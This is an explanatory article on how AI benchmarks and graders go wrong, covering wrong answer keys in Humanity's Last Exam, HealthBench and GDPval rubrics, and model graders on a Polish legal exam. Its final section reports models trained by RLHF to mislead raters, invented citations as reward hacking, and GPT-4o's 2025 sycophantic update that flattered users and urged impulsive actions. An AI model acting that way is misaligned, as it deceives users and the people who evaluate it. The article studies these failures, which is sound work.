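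- each answer gets one of two scores, such as right or wrong
- the trusted labels come from an independent random sample
- the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average

It holds however many answers the grader labels. A slightly weaker version covers graders that give scores on a continuous scale.

The limit comes from the correlation between the grader's scores and the true scores. With unlimited labels from the grader, the best method multiplies the value of each trusted label by:

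1 / (1 − correlation²)

For the grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and a model that is right half the time, the squared correlation is 0.375. Each trusted label then provides as much information as 1.6 labels would without the grader, so 625 labels can give the same precision as 1,000. Reducing the number of trusted labels by more than half would require a squared correlation above 0.5, which the theorem rules out for a grader that is no more accurate than the model.

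The theorem doesn't cover Shen and colleagues' method because the method accepts some bias, but the method depends on having the right range for the grader's error rates. The theorem also doesn't apply when the grader is more accurate than the model it grades. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, savings of more than half were rare and appeared only when the strongest models of the time graded much weaker ones. A developer testing its newest model usually has no stronger grader.

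## Expert exam questions: errors in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam

A developer without a stronger grader can turn to subject experts. For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists wrote difficult questions and supplied the answers. The exam has 2,500 public questions, 41% in mathematics, each with one short reference answer. Later audits found that many of these answers are wrong or disputable, and the way the organizers selected questions helps explain why.

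### How the organizers chose the questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company, released the exam in early 2025. They describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026):

1. A contributor wrote a question, a short answer and a detailed solution.
2. Software put the question to several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. On a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, since it might have guessed.
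3. Reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements. Each question received between one and three reviews.
4. The organizers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question the models could not answer, and about 13,000 succeeded. The organizers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and they offered co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question.

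The reviewers mainly checked whether a question followed the guidelines. They didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, according to the exam's preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). After the release, the organizers invited the public to report errors and checked each report by hand.

### A grader that compares but doesn't solve

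About three quarters of the questions require an exact answer, which a model may write in a different form from the key. The organizers therefore use a model grader, o3-mini, instead of a script. The grader receives the question, the response and the key, then picks out the final answer and explains any meaningful difference from the key. It marks the answer correct if it matches the key or, for numbers, is within a small margin of it. The organizers instruct the grader not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the key.

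Comparing an answer with the key is much easier for a model than judging whether the answer is correct, and the model can accept 0.5 when the key has 1/2. But if the key is wrong, even a perfect comparison will fail every correct answer and pass any answer that repeats the contributor's mistake. Phan and colleagues report that a model also compared answers with the key when contributors first submitted their questions. If that model failed to recognize a correct answer, an easy question could be accepted as one that no model could solve.

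The grader also ignores how the model reached its answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with PhDs labeled 300 solutions that three strong models wrote for problems from HLE and other science tests, and found that 35.2% relied on an invalid shortcut. Only one expert labeled each solution, so the figure is approximate, but a correct final answer is still weak evidence of correct reasoning.

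### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

If every model fails a question, the question may be hard or its key may be wrong. A filter that keeps whatever the models fail will keep both kinds. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 5% have wrong keys. The models miss 10% of the questions with sound keys and all of those with wrong keys:

| | Submitted | Left after the filter |
|---|---|---|
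| Sound key | 950 | 95 |
| Wrong key | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 145 |
| Share with a wrong key | 5% | 34% |

The contributors were right 95% of the time, yet about a third of the remaining questions have wrong keys. In general:

share wrong after filtering = w / (w + (1 − w) × m)

Here w is the share of submitted keys that are wrong, and m is the share of correctly keyed questions that the models miss. As models improve, wrong keys make up a larger share of those that remain. If the models miss half of the correctly keyed questions, 9.5% of the remaining keys are wrong, but if they miss only 2%, the figure is 72%. Careful review can remove many of these errors. In the example, reviewers who caught four out of five wrong keys would leave 10 wrong keys among 105 questions. But they would have to work out the answers, which the exam's reviewers didn't have to do under the five-minute rule.

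The example assumes that no model's answer matches a wrong key. If a model makes the same mistake as the contributor, its answer will match the key and the filter will drop the question, so the true concentration of wrong keys is somewhat lower.

On the real exam, about 19% of attempts got past the models. Wrong keys in only about 5% of all attempts would have been enough to produce wrong keys in 29% of those that got past. This is a rough calculation, because contributors could try several versions of a question and reviewers later removed most of those that got through.

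### FutureHouse's check against the literature

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The auditors found peer-reviewed evidence that directly conflicted with the official answer for 29 ± 3.7% of these questions (95% confidence interval).

*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse checked 321 questions with independent experts and Crow, its agent for searching and reading scientific papers. The literature contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence. About half of the answers would therefore fail a standard that requires them to be clearly right.

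FutureHouse's audit compared the exam's answers with published papers and called the contradicted answers "likely wrong". The papers can also be mistaken or out of date. News coverage, such as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*, dropped "likely" and added "or misleading". FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models fail, and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

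### The rarest noble gas

One of the disputed questions asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists first made that year. A model that answers radon, the rarest noble gas found in nature, gets no credit.

FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson. Chemists predict it would be a solid, and some argue it is too reactive to count as noble. Papers from 2002 on the Earth's noble gases don't include it in terrestrial matter.

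The contributor could reply that oganesson is the rarest element in group 18 of the periodic table, the column chemists call the noble gases. By that definition, the key is right. The two sides can agree on every fact about oganesson and still disagree about what "noble gas" and "terrestrial matter" mean here. Changing the key to "radon" would only favor the other definition, so the question needs rewriting. A clear version would ask for the rarest naturally occurring noble gas, but models would probably have answered that correctly, and the filter would have removed it.

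In other cases, it is clearer how to settle the dispute. One question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable once opened in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour, based on a US pharmacy standard. The auditors and an independent expert read the standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring an ampule's contents to be used immediately. Anyone can check this against the text of the standard.

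Another answer depends on whether anyone has recorded adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, feeding on nectar. The contributor mentioned several papers, but the auditors couldn't find them. Their failed search is weaker evidence of an error than the pharmacy rule, because one overlooked paper would prove the key right.

### Why the organizers found 18%, or 25%

The organizers responded by conducting their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports an expert disagreement rate of about 18% for that subset. Several experts examined each question, and its author could answer their objections. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's result.

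The organizers take the difference as a reason to use several reviewers. In some cases one reviewer knew of an important source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. If 18% of the keys are wrong and a lone expert catches them all, the expert would have to object wrongly to only about 9% of the correct keys to bring the total to 25%. But the extra seven points could also include real errors that reviewers were talked out of by the question's author, who knows the question best but also has the most reason to defend it.

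The organizers also argue that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm in the literature. This is a fair objection to FutureHouse's method, but it is hard to reconcile with the organizers' statement that every answer is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

The organizers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam as a whole. Students from leading US universities worked through two samples of 200 questions, and the organizers corrected the exam after each round. Phan and colleagues give the sample size as 300 and call the auditors expert reviewers. With samples of this size, chance could move the estimate by about five points either way. The organizers consider the rate normal for a well-known test and cite SNLI, among others. But people can disagree about an SNLI item without anyone being wrong, whereas each exam question has only one permitted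 answer, which must be right. If 15% to 18% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answered everything correctly would score only 82% to 85%.

### HLE-Verified

The largest revision, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came in February 2026 from a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team separately checked the problem, the answer and the explanatory solution for all 2,500 questions.

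In the first stage, outside experts judged each part of every question. Several models also tried each problem, with eight attempts allowed, to show where they consistently disagreed with the key. Alibaba's experts then made the final decision, and 668 questions passed unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the flawed questions, models suggested others, and the in-house experts chose or combined them to produce 1,143 repaired questions. The team left the remaining 689 as uncertain because settling them would have required rarer expertise, outside sources or assumptions the question didn't state.

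It would be a mistake to conclude that 73% of the exam was wrong. Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and many of the uncertain answers may be correct. The team measured the effect on scores using text-only questions. The last two columns cover only those with a repaired problem or answer:

| Model | Full exam, original | Full exam, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised |
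|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The full-exam gains in the paper's text differ from these by up to 0.7 points. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max have identical original scores in both places, which may be a copying error.

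The wrong keys had lowered every model's score, but the order stayed the same apart from the tie between those two. Similarly, disputed relevance labels often leave a ranking of search systems intact. The gaps between models did change, and Gemini's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8.

Every model did better on the repaired questions than on the revised exam as a whole. This fits the account of the filter, since every model can fail an easy question if its key is wrong. But models also helped with the repairs. If that help moved the experts toward answers that models tend to give, scores would rise even if the new keys were wrong.

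The repairs also make the models appear less overconfident. The organizers had reported that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. On the repaired questions, the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 to 28 on the exam's own measure. Apparently, some of the confident answers that had been marked wrong were right.

### Checking only what the models got wrong

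A physics audit from September 2026 produced a larger score increase. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty and graduate researchers, mostly from Yale, examine questions in their own subfields. They kept 116 of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions, and the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

To save the experts' time, the team audited only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions equals about 95.5 correct answers. If the model scored zero on the 86 excluded questions, removing them would raise its score to 82% without changing the grade of any answer, so the exclusions alone could explain the whole rise.

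That doesn't make the removals unjustified. Failing a question that has no sound answer shows nothing about the model. The scores of two models that weren't used to select the questions also rose by 24 to 29 points. But this kind of audit can only find errors that lowered the model's score. If GPT-5.6-Sol's answer matched a wrong key, the question stayed in and the answer counted as correct.

*BioEVAL* (2026) tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice bioengineering questions, then sent reviewers the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had answered correctly. A random sample of all the questions would be even better for estimating an error rate, though the experts would spend more of their time checking answers that were already correct.

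### When experts, papers and models disagree

An auditor who overrules an answer key needs a better authority than the contributor, and it isn't always obvious who that is. Zhai and colleagues revised the answer to a question about speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes text and a slower target model accepts or rejects it. The question asked what acceptance rate to expect in a sanity check where both are the same model. The contributor answered "less than 1" because graphics chips compute the two models' probabilities slightly differently. The auditors changed this to exactly 1, which is what theory predicts. They say the original answer confuses theory with engineering noise, but an engineer running that check might well see a rate just below 1.

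Published literature can settle a question about a pharmacy rule, but it would have been little help here. A panel of experts can consider unpublished knowledge, though its verdict depends on who is on the panel and whether the question's author takes part. Agreement among models can show which answers to check, but it can't establish which are correct because models share errors.

The auditors also have their own interests. The organizers estimated the error rate of their own exam and declared no competing interests. FutureHouse's audit showcased its literature agent and used published papers as the standard, which suited that tool. Alibaba tested its own Qwen models on an exam it had revised, although Qwen3-Max gained less than most of its rivals. Ansari's team, which includes researchers at Jump Trading, had no model in the comparison but suspected from the start that the low physics scores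 were misleading. These interests are a reason to publish the evidence for each change to the answer key so that others can check it, though they don't show that any audit is wrong.

The organizers have promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, replaced the original exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

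## Medical advice and office work: experts, rubrics and model graders

Advice to a worried patient or a sales forecast for a client can be good in many ways, unlike the answer to an exam question with one short solution. OpenAI's HealthBench scores medical replies against criteria that physicians wrote in advance. In GDPval, also from OpenAI, professionals compare finished pieces of office work without knowing who made them.

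### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. OpenAI generated some of the conversations with software and got others from people who were trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. For every conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of what a good reply should contain or avoid. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese medical benchmark, reports 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

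The physicians also set the weights. According to TechRound, a criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful. A model grader, GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides separately for each criterion whether the reply meets it. The score for one conversation is:

score = (positive points earned − penalties) / all positive points available

A longer reply has more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI also reports a score adjusted for length. Artificial Analysis applies this adjustment by subtracting 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding the same amount for every 500 below.

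### One conversation worked through

In this imaginary example, a 58-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight for an hour and asks whether an antacid would help. Two models reply, and the grader checks both replies against five criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | met | met |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | +5 | met | not met |
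| Asks about breathlessness or arm pain | +3 | not met | not met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | met | met |
| Suggests that he could drive himself to hospital | −6 | met | not met |

The positive points add up to 20. Reply A earns 17 and loses 6, which leaves 11, or 55%. It is 3,000 characters long, so the length adjustment lowers its score to 49%. Reply B earns 12 points, or 60%, and the adjustment raises its score to 63% because it is only 1,500 characters long.

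Reply B wins because of the penalty for driving. If the physician had set that penalty at 2 points instead of 6, reply A would have 15 points, or 75%, and 69% after the adjustment for length. That would beat reply B, even though both replies and all ten of the grader's verdicts would be the same.

### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of doctors. It agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This result is less reassuring if doctors often disagree. If two doctors gave the same verdict on 75% of the criteria, for example, a grader that matched that rate would still contradict a doctor on a quarter of them.

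The check also covers only part of the rubrics. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes OpenAI's comparison set as 29,511 judgments on 3,671 conversations, with two to five physicians for each judgment. All the judgments concern "consensus" criteria, which are general enough to apply to many conversations. Most HealthBench criteria are each specific to one conversation, and graders can differ more on those.

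*MeditronFO* found such a difference after replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemma-4-31B as the grader. Gemma was more lenient on the criteria specific to one conversation. An OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, scored higher under Gemma with little reasoning than OpenAI had reported for it under GPT-4.1 with a lot of reasoning. The gap between the graders varied with the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant wouldn't remove it. Two HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same grader.

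OpenAI also tested GPT-4.1 itself, and both it and o3, another OpenAI model, outscored the physicians who wrote their own replies. Grading one criterion at a time leaves GPT-4.1 less room to favor its own style than judging overall preference would, but it doesn't rule this out. Another possible reason for the physicians' lower scores is that a doctor's short reply can be sound advice and still miss many of the 11 or so criteria it is graded on.

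In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to clinicians instead of mostly to patients. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose the test's 525 cases from 15,079 conversations that physicians had with a chatbot. GPT-5.4 grades the replies, and the adjustment for length is about half as large. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians has the best published score that *MDIA* lists, 59%. *MDIA* warns of a possible conflict of interest when one company sells the leading product, builds the test and supplies the grader, as OpenAI does here.

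### How GDPval compares finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and industrial engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For each task, they supplied a request, any files needed to carry it out, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. At least three reviewers checked every task.

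The main results come from 220 of these tasks. Other professionals in the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabeled products. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model produced three versions for every task, and three graders compared each version with the human expert's work. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

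The graders could sometimes guess which product came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The researchers removed model names from the files but left the style as it was, because editing it would have altered the work being graded.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's product, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Then:

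agreement = 1 − (difference between the two verdicts)

If one grader prefers the model's product and another declares a tie, that counts as half an agreement. By this measure, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time on average, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time.

Random guessing would score 50% on this measure, so the experts were 21 points above chance and the automated grader was 16 points above. Both scores were highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from an expert's and seldom won. Agreement is likely to fall as models improve. The automated grader also did worse on strong OpenAI models, which is consistent with self-preference. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader couldn't grade them reliably, and they still recommend using human experts as graders.

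Experts probably disagree partly because they value different things, and GDPval's instructions leave each expert to decide what matters most. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. An accountant who cares most about the figures may choose GPT-5's spreadsheet, while a colleague who has to show the spreadsheet to a client may choose Claude's.

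### GDPval with model graders only

Hiring experts for an hour per comparison is expensive, and Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA in which models do all the grading. It first used a single grader, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June 2026 the firm switched to a panel of three models and set the scale so that the human experts' work rated about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

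In the current version, 2.1, the panel consists of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis draws one of them to compare each pair of models' work, which spreads any one grader's bias across the ranking but leaves each verdict to a single model. A high rating therefore means that model graders chose a model's work more often. The firm now fixes the scale by giving one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1600. The 2025 agreement figures can't show how well the ratings match expert opinion now, because both the graders and the work they grade have changed.

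*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gave the grader a rubric for each GDPval task as well as the two products. Three small models were used as graders, and any two of them gave exactly the same verdict on 72% to 77% of comparisons. Even with a rubric, the models still had to weigh each strength and weakness to make an overall choice.

### What a rubric settles in advance

Agreement is much higher when graders only check the criteria one by one. *MKA* (2026), a test of models on professional tasks, applied GDPval's method of comparing graders to single criteria. Experts judged one model's output for each of 50 tasks, and their agreement with one another was 0.996 on a version of kappa for several graders. The kappa between the model grader and the experts was 0.911, which corresponds to the same verdict about 96% of the time.

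The *MKA* team expected this, because its criteria ask for things such as a computed value within a stated tolerance, a required field or a particular format. They had also selected the study's criteria to focus on facts, figures and structure. The experts in *MKA* agreed about whether a product met the criteria, but nobody asked them whether the criteria were the right ones. GDPval's experts had to judge both at once and agreed far less.

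A rubric raises agreement by settling disputes before grading begins. Two cardiologists could easily agree that reply A suggests driving to hospital, even if one would deduct 2 points for this and the other 6. Once a physician has written "−6" in the rubric, neither cardiologist's view of the penalty affects the score, so the agreement figures don't reflect their disagreement.

Vague criteria leave much more to the grader's judgment. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites older research on school assessment, which found that raters interpret vague criteria differently or fall back on their overall impression. With a criterion like "Gives appropriate safety advice", each cardiologist could apply their own standards to reply A.

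### Does it matter who writes the criteria?

If the important judgments are in the rubric, changing its author should change the grades. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a benchmark, RubricBench, in which replacing criteria written by models with criteria written by human experts raised the accuracy of model graders by about 27%. This is good evidence that the author matters, although some of the gain may be automatic if the people who supplied the correct verdicts had the same priorities as those who wrote the criteria.

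The same question arises in Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025), in *GREEKBARBENCH*, who tested models on the Greek bar exam. The official examiners compare each answer with a suggested solution and give it a mark out of 10 at their own discretion. For the benchmark, lawyers marked the passages in each solution that an answer should cover, and highlighted the words that mattered most. The researchers then measured how closely each model grader's comparisons of five models matched those of two lawyers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

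| Model grader | Without marked passages | With marked passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.751 | 0.794 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.695 | 0.708 |
| Krikri 8B | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.542 | 0.372 |

The marked passages helped five of the seven graders, two of them only slightly, and made the other two worse. The lawyers who marked the passages apparently belonged to the same small team that graded the answers. A grader that follows their markings should agree with them more, but might not agree more with a third lawyer who considers other passages essential. A more direct test would be to have several experts separately write rubrics for the same tasks, then compare the resulting rankings.

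Criteria can also suit one country better than another. *ClinConsensus*, whose cases follow Chinese clinical practice, notes that HealthBench doesn't cover guidelines specific to China. A reply that follows a Chinese guideline could lose points under a rubric written by a physician trained elsewhere, and a second physician from the same background might not notice the problem with the rubric.

### The Polish exam

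A detailed answer and a list of criteria don't guarantee that a model will grade well. Poland's National Appeal Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it take an exam in which they write a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the 2025 exam under its time limit, without seeing the case beforehand. The official examining committee marked the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, using a list of the correct legal findings and criteria drawn from the committee's documents.

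| Model | Marked by | Legal provisions (of 30) | Factual analysis (of 30) | Language and style (of 10) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Committee | 0 | 5 | 7 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | 28 | 27 | 8 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Committee | 0 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 28 | 27 | 8 | 90 |
| Bielik 11B | Committee | 0 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Bielik 11B | GPT-4o | 28 | 25 | 8 | 85 |

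The pass mark is 50, so all three models failed by the committee's scores and passed easily by GPT-4o's. The two sets of scores were closest on language and style. On the use of legal provisions, the committee gave every model zero and GPT-4o gave every model 28. The committee found citations to articles of law that don't exist, citations to real articles that didn't apply, and in GPT-4.1's case an "invented" legal problem.

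Subtracting a fixed number of points from GPT-4o's marks wouldn't correct them, because the gaps between models also differed. The committee scored GPT-4.1 and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, 29 points apart, while GPT-4o scored them three points apart and ranked Claude first. GPT-4o also missed errors it should have caught from its own list of findings. According to that list, a single member could hear the case, but GPT-4.1's judgment named a panel of several.

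The committee members admitted that the judgments had looked convincing to them too at first glance. They saw the faults only when they read closely. GPT-4o's comments suggest that it mostly graded surface features.

The study is small, with three judgments on one case and a single model grader that is now old. The committee knew that models had written the texts, because secrecy rules prevented a blind test. This may have made the members stricter, though they said the work was too poor for it to matter. Strictness can't explain the nonexistent articles, since anyone can check that they don't exist.

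The exam's criteria were also much broader than HealthBench's. A grader awarding up to 30 points for choosing, interpreting and applying the law correctly has to do most of the legal analysis itself. GPT-4o had the correct findings but no instructions on how many points each was worth. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, divides grading more finely, with between 44 and 90 pass-or-fail criteria per task.

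### Challenging a criterion

The main argument for rubrics is that other people can see what the author decided and object to it. A cardiologist who thinks 6 points is too much for the advice about driving can change the number and recalculate every model's score. GDPval's experts instead choose the product they prefer. They wrote down their reasons, which the researchers sorted to find out why models lost, but nobody could recalculate the win rate from those reasons.

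A critic can also distinguish a wrong criterion from a sound one that the grader applied badly. Whether a criterion is wrong is a question for physicians or lawyers, but a second reader can check how the grader applied it against the text. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a benchmark, RubricEval, that tests model graders on single criteria for this reason.

This works only if the rubrics are public. OpenAI publishes HealthBench's conversations and criteria, so any physician can examine them. Harvey keeps the 120 tasks in its main test private so that developers can't train models on them, and has released only a few separate examples. Outsiders have to trust Harvey's lawyers on the private tasks.

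A missing criterion is also harder to notice than a bad one. Harvey found one by asking legal experts which of two comprehensive responses they preferred. Invented content turned out to be a main reason for their choices. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark with Harvey, had been reporting the share of criteria that each model met. In the new version, two models in turn check for statements that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and a single serious one reduces the score for the whole task to zero.

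That check doesn't cover citations of statutes or case law, so it could still miss the nonexistent articles that the Polish committee found. The rubric could catch them only if its author had included a criterion for them.

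## Answers that raters cannot check

The Polish examiners were experts and read closely enough to catch the nonexistent articles of law. Many raters have neither the knowledge nor the time to do this. They still give a verdict, which may reflect only how convincing the answer looks.

### Hiding a known answer from the rater

To measure how often such raters are wrong, researchers use questions whose answers they know. They show the rater a question and a model's answer, without the correct answer, and ask whether the model is right. They then compare the rater's verdicts with the correct answers to calculate the rater's false positive and false negative rates.

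The hidden answers have to come from a more reliable source than the rater. For QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with passages of several thousand words, the answers come from three to five people who worked without a time limit. For APPS, a set of programming problems, a program counts as correct if it passes all the stored tests for its problem, which average 34. Both sources can be wrong, but a rater with a few minutes has much less evidence.

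Researchers can only measure how accurate raters are on questions that somebody can answer, so they have to assume that raters would behave similarly on questions that nobody can answer.

### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used both tests to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to get higher predicted ratings. If people approve some wrong answers, this training could make a model more convincing without making it right more often.

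The researchers trained small models with 7 billion parameters and had people judge answers the models gave before and after training, using 250 questions per task. For the reading task, they hired 35 freelancers, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, they hired ten students, who had ten minutes per answer and could run the program on their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had answered.

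| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both times, so the raters' false positive rate rose because wrong answers had become harder to recognize. The raters hadn't become careless, as the students spent an average of 558 seconds on a program from the trained model and 540 seconds on one from the original. When the researchers trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled raters far less often.

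### A replication that failed

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code behind these results. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts, describes serious flaws. During training, the software cut the reading passages to about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings never saw the passage, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it.

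The researchers repeated the training with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, using the signal based on Chatbot Arena votes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the predicted ratings rose.

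Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't read long sources either. But the paper hadn't mentioned this, and a model that can't see the relevant text can learn little except how to sound right. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. The original figures are still evidence that people with only a few minutes can miss many errors, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading.

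A later study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), reports a mild form of the problem in models that companies had released and that nobody had deliberately corrupted. Invented references make an answer look well sourced, and a reader can't tell that they are invented without looking them up. The paper points out that the people who rate answers for training usually skip this step because it is expensive.

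### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can also reward a model for qualities that its developer doesn't want. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update's training included a new signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company didn't notice the problem before release. Its standard test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. The small group of users who tried the new version in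 comparison tests also seemed to like it.

Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the users' ratings, and it released the update. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

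OpenAI's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Users know whether a reply is pleasant, but as raters they can't easily judge how months of such replies will affect them.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when comparison tests look good. Its account includes no measurements of how much more sycophantic the model had become, so outsiders can't tell whether the new tests would have caught the change.

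### Why more raters may not help

As with panels of model graders, a majority vote removes only the mistakes that raters don't share. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, and more careful raters supplied the ground truth. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If the workers' mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every sentence, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Voting therefore removed some errors, but many workers were wrong about the same sentences.

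When most raters make the same mistake, adding raters makes the result worse. Suppose the first pair of false positive rates from Wen's reading task, 41% before training and 65% after, applied to every wrong answer, with each rater deciding independently. A majority vote would then approve wrong answers this often:

| Number of raters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 65% |
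| 5 | 33% | 76% |
| 101 | 3% | more than 99% |

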